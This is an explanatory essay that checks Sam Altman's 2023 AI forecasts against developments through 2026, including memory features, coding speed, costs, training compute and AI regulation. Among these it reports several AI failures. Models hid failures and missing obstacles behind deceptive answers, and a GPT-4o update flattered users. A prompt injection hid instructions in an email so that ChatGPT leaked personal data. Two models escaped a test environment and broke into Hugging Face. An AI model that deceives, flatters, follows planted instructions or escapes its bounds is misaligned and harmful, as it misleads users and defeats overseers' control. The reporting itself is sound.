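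A failed task does less harm if the agent admits the failure, which o3 often did not do. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, and GPT-5's reasoning model 9%. In coding tasks that OpenAI had made difficult or impossible, the rates were 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5's reasoning model.

Later models were often more honest, but not always. When its search tool was unavailable, GPT-6 Astra failed to admit it about a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI then cancelled the release of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour, according to a New York Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

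GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that some early testers also complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon. OpenAI believes that some of these testers missed last-minute improvements.

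### Memory and personality

Altman's promise of different styles and "sets of assumptions" was much easier to keep. Since July 2023, ChatGPT had let users write standing instructions about themselves and the answers they wanted, so part of what he promised existed before the interview. The newer features took less effort to use.

| Date | Feature | First users |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | Memory of facts and preferences from earlier chats | Small test group; most Plus subscribers from 29 April |
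| 10 April 2025 | Memory that draws on all past chats | Plus and Pro subscribers |
| 7 August 2025 | Preset personalities | ChatGPT users |
| August 2025 | Automatic use of Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Contacts | Pro subscribers |
| 25 September 2025 | Pulse, a daily briefing | Pro subscribers, on phones |

Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* that the first personalities were Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In November 2025, OpenAI replaced or renamed several of them and added others, including Professional and Quirky. By then, a teacher could tell ChatGPT once which age group she taught, choose a brisk tone, and expect it to use both in later conversations. This part of the forecast came true within the two years.

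Trying to please users can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that was supposed to improve its personality. Users soon posted examples of its absurd flattery, including praise for terrible business ideas and for a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and the new reward had weakened the one that kept flattery in check. Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some cases. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off before release. But the usual test results looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that point.

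OpenAI then built one and used its scores in training. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 for sycophancy, the technical term for such flattery, against 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, OpenAI found that sycophantic replies had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Altman had been right that people wanted very different things. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people missed the older model's warmth that OpenAI brought it back for subscribers.

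### Email and calendars

The forecast about personal data also came true, though later and for fewer people. From August 2025, a Pro subscriber who connected a Google account could ask about next week's meetings, and ChatGPT would check the calendar without being told to. Pulse did research overnight without being asked, based on past chats and the user's feedback, and presented the results as cards in the morning. With access to email and a calendar, it could draft a meeting agenda or suggest restaurants for an upcoming trip.

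The other half of the claim was that ChatGPT would be able to book appointments the way its user likes. By January 2026, ChatGPT could remember that someone disliked early meetings, and an agent that OpenAI had launched in July 2025 could operate a booking website, but users still had to combine these abilities themselves. OpenAI had announced no feature that learned a person's booking habits and reliably acted on them, so this half of the claim was at best partly true when the two years ended.

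By late 2026, ChatGPT was much closer to the assistant Altman had described. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can organize a user's calendar, draft summaries in their email and follow their writing style. In September 2026, OpenAI also introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model.

Access to private data creates a security problem that ChatGPT mostly didn't have in early 2023. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, web page or document, and a model that reads the text may follow them as if they came from its user. Security specialists call this prompt injection. In September 2025, the security company Radware described an attack on ChatGPT's research tool that used an ordinary-looking email containing invisible text. When the user asked ChatGPT to go through the inbox, the hidden text directed it to collect personal details from other messages and send them to the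 attacker. OpenAI had already fixed the flaw when Radware described it.

Defences have improved since. OpenAI reports that in tests with 1,810 attacks on agents, the security company Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker needs only one success, but if the attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.6% chance of succeeding against GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also trains the model to ask for approval before it sends certain messages or makes purchases. With those rules in place, GPT-6 Astra still caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorized transaction, in 3.0% of workplace tests that OpenAI had designed to provoke mistakes.

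## What did he say about AI smarter than people, and how has that held up?

Altman gave no dates for his boldest predictions to Gates. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, he starts with the AI of 2023, which could do tasks but not jobs. The next step would be "a little agent" that could write a whole program and ask its user a few questions along the way. Someday an AI might be able to start and run a company, and then perhaps one could discover new physics.

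### Programs, companies and physics

Agents can now write whole programs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described how 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. It had about 100,000 lines, cost just under $20,000 and could compile the Linux operating system, though the code it produced was rather slow. Carlini left the programming to the agents but put a lot of work into the tests that showed them whether their code worked.

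By July 2026, OpenAI's agents could do long technical jobs that nobody had asked for. During an internal test, two of its models escaped their closed environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They were looking for material to help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Altman had imagined an agent that would check with its user as it worked, but these models did not.

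The evidence on companies is weaker. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Altman pointed to startups in which two or three founders direct a huge number of agents. He said that nobody could have worked at that scale a year earlier. But people still found and run these companies. The best-known trial of an AI in charge is a small shop that Anthropic let Claude manage in its office in 2025. Claude lost money in the first month, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Newer models with better tools mostly stopped the losses later that year. Today's models would probably do better still, though running a shop in a friendly office is much easier than running a company that has to find its own market.

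The clearest case in physics came in February 2026, a month after the two-year window closed. Physicists working with OpenAI published a formula for an interaction that most physicists had assumed could not happen between gluons, the particles that bind quarks together inside protons. They had worked out the simplest cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their results, found a pattern and proposed the general formula, and an internal OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours finding a proof. The result is new physics in a modest sense. The physicists chose the question, and the formula follows from an existing theory, so it is not a new law of nature.

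Altman seems to have got the order wrong. AI has made discoveries in theoretical physics, and much bigger ones in mathematics, but no one has yet shown that it can start and run an ordinary company. This is probably because a proof can be checked in days, while a bad business decision may take months to show. Altman had told Gates about a similar surprise. Seven or ten years earlier, most forecasters had expected AI to affect blue-collar work first and creative work last, and the opposite happened.

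Experiments may slow down the next discoveries. Altman expects big progress in biology and medicine but admits that experts disagree about how much AI can help when experiments are slow and data is scarce. Sanders gives the example of rentosertib, a lung drug that Insilico Medicine created with generative AI. Designing the molecule faster would not shorten its current trial, which should enrol 320 patients and follow them for 52 weeks.

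### Were programmers really three times as fast?

Altman also told Gates, "Right now, maybe we can speed up a programmer 3x," and said this was about what OpenAI saw. A programmer working three times as fast would finish the same work in 67% less time.

The most favourable controlled study of the period came fairly close. Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built on an OpenAI model, took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 for the others, so Copilot made them about 2.3 times as fast. But this was one small, self-contained task. Cui and colleagues studied the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by about 26%.

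In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The trial covered 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that the 16 developers knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Altman didn't explain how OpenAI had measured his figure. If he was relying on programmers' impressions, the true number could have been much lower.

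METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought both estimates probably understated the time saved, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Even a 38% saving would make a programmer only 1.6 times as fast. The tools available in late 2026 are much stronger than those METR tested, so these trials don't show how fast programmers are now.

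Altman thought speed was the less interesting part. He compared AI with the move from punch cards to modern programming languages, which let people write kinds of software they would never have attempted otherwise. A trial that times people on tasks they had already planned can't measure whether AI has a similar effect. But "3x" was too high for ordinary programming in 2023.

### The price of an answer

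Altman told Gates that AI would stay on a "very steep improvement curve" for at least the next five or ten years. That period runs to late 2028 at the earliest, so it is too soon to judge the forecast, but the first three years fit his description.

He also expected the cost of intelligence to fall "so close to zero" that it would transform society. As evidence, he said OpenAI had cut the cost of running GPT-3 by a factor of 40 in a little over three years, or roughly threefold a year. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so it would grow only about threefold in that time.

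Prices have since fallen even faster. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a price of one dollar would fall to about a twentieth of a cent in three years. In one of Epoch's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months, a 750-fold drop and far more than the average rate would give. The two measures aren't quite the same, since Altman's figure covers one model and Epoch's allows a newer, smaller model to replace an older one. Developers may also tune small models to do well on popular tests, in which case the price of AI that is equally useful in practice has fallen more slowly.

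But cheaper answers have not made AI cheap overall, because people keep asking harder questions. Altman said in 2023 that $20 a month was the most GPT-4 would ever cost. He was right about GPT-4, and free users had a better model by May 2024, but a year after the interview OpenAI was selling a $200 subscription. The Navier–Stokes proof cost several million dollars in computation. Altman now describes building computing capacity as one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), a Chinese version of an August interview with the podcaster David Senra.

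In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the cost of intelligence should eventually fall close to the cost of electricity, which sets a floor. He had told Gates that intelligence and energy were the two biggest inputs to quality of life, and that he wanted both to become much cheaper. So far, his forecast of cheaper intelligence has held up very well for a fixed level of intelligence, but much less well for the best available.

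### How much bigger than GPT-4?

Altman expected "things that are smarter than us". When he discussed regulation with Gates, he was thinking of future systems with 100,000 or a million times the computing power of GPT-4. He probably meant the computation used in training, though he didn't specify.

No known model comes close to that. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 25 times as many. Companies no longer publish these figures, so the size of the largest training run of 2026 is a guess. Epoch found that the largest runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest would now take a few hundred times as many operations as GPT-4's did.

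At the same rate, a training run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's would arrive around 2030, and one a million times its size a year or two later. Even these dates may be optimistic. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch examined the supply of electricity, chips and data and concluded that a run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030.

Altman may have overestimated how much training computation it would take to make AI worrying. He began calling for limits on AI when the largest models were probably hundreds of times smaller than the ones he had described to Gates. Some of the progress since GPT-4 has come from better training methods and from letting models work longer on each problem, as the 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes did.

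### The dates he gave later

Gates said that, for the first time, the chance of AI taking over even work like his on malaria within 20 years was "not zero". Altman gave no date then but has given many since.

On 23 September 2024, Altman wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and 3,000 is December 2032. He was bolder about the near future in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that the takeoff had started and that he expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. The prediction about novel insights came true, as AI's work in mathematics in 2026 shows.

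In October 2025 he announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might fail completely. In August 2026 he gave interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), in TIME. He now considered the model Astra to be at intern level, which would meet the first goal on time, and expected OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Ledge.ai's *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026).

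The AGI forecast is hard to check because it is partly a prediction about what Altman will call AGI. In July, he described AGI as very close and GPT-5.6 as near the threshold, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. When OpenAI released Astra in September, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman welcomed people to "the AGI era". In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman accepted the usual definition of AGI but thought that arguing over whether a model met it missed the point.

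He has used the term "the singularity", the point at which AI-driven change becomes too fast for people to follow, even more loosely. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July 2026. In December he said that people were "on the eve" of it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. Taken literally, these statements put the singularity further away in December than in July. He also told his December hosts that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

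A sceptic can accept the mathematical results and still doubt the dates. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress people describe. Patel, a podcaster, expects superintelligence by 2030, but he thinks it is "totally wrong" to conclude that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work, because current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. An assistant that doesn't learn a job the way a new employee does may be less useful than its test scores suggest. Some researchers also doubt a fast takeoff because computing power and energy are limited and the real world is complicated.

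The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy because organizations change slowly. Altman has conceded much of this. He told Senra that when GPT-4 came out he expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, and that he had misjudged the speed. People kept buying from the same companies and working in familiar ways. He said that he, too, still opens his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list by hand, although he has the coding agent Codex.

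The concession also bears on what he told Gates was the "scary part" of AI, how fast society and the labour market would have to adapt. He now says he is rather glad of the inertia because it makes the transition smoother. His forecasts of what AI would be able to do have therefore held up much better than his forecasts of how quickly it would change everyone's lives.

### Inspectors for five clusters

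Altman told Gates that the most powerful future systems would need a global regulator, and suggested basing it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. Under Altman's proposal, companies could do what they wanted below a very high threshold of computing power. He guessed that five clusters in the world might exceed it. Their owners would have to admit the equivalent of weapons inspectors, and the AI models on those clusters would have to undergo a safety audit and pass tests during training and before release.

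The idea has a practical advantage, since a huge data centre is hard to hide and an inspector can count its chips. Altman admitted that smaller systems could still go wrong, "probably pretty badly" in some cases. He wanted the inspections only for the biggest risks.

Gates doubted that anyone could enforce it. He said nuclear regulation doesn't work for weapons, though it works for civilian uses because everyone wants to share safety practices. Stopping the whole world from doing something dangerous would almost require a global government, and countries already struggle to cooperate on climate and terrorism. People also cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down at all.

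Altman agreed that a request for a slowdown would be "really hard" and proposed asking for inspections instead. He said that almost all the heads of state he spoke to on his 2023 world trip supported the idea. That doesn't fully answer Gates, because a leader can like the idea of inspections and still refuse to let inspectors in.

Altman was less consistent about regulation in the US. In May 2023, he urged the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he agreed that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" and asked for rules that would not slow American companies. His support for international oversight either lasted longer or came back. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he said again that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI.

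Altman's tone changed after the Hugging Face break-in, which he told Fortune was OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. In September 2026 he argued that a company should not train or release a model without a credible case that people could control it. OpenAI also proposed shared ways to classify and report incidents, with national AI safety institutes working through a US Commerce Department centre (Curi, 2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*). On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether 10% or 0.1%. He wanted common testing standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

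The politics went roughly as Gates had feared. A day before Altman's speech, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace. However, American and Chinese officials had just discussed warning each other about AI incidents that threatened national security. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other American companies signed a White House accord on safety practices, but its commitments are voluntary, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Altman called it "much better than nothing" and said that more would be necessary, according to *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* (Stan, 2026).

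On 30 November, Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and putting safeguards in place before each increase, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week later, Altman asked for shared limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. He was not very confident that it would go well for people if a company simply let it run. He said he regretted reaching this conclusion, as someone who naturally favours faster technology.

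In 2023 Altman described AI to Gates as an "unstoppable technological course" and carefully avoided asking anyone to slow down. He is now asking for a limit on speed, which he had said would be harder to get. It would also be harder to inspect than a count of chips, because there is no agreed way to measure how much smarter than people a model is, or how much of its successor it designed. Altman doesn't think the limit has to be permanent, because he expects people to get smarter too.
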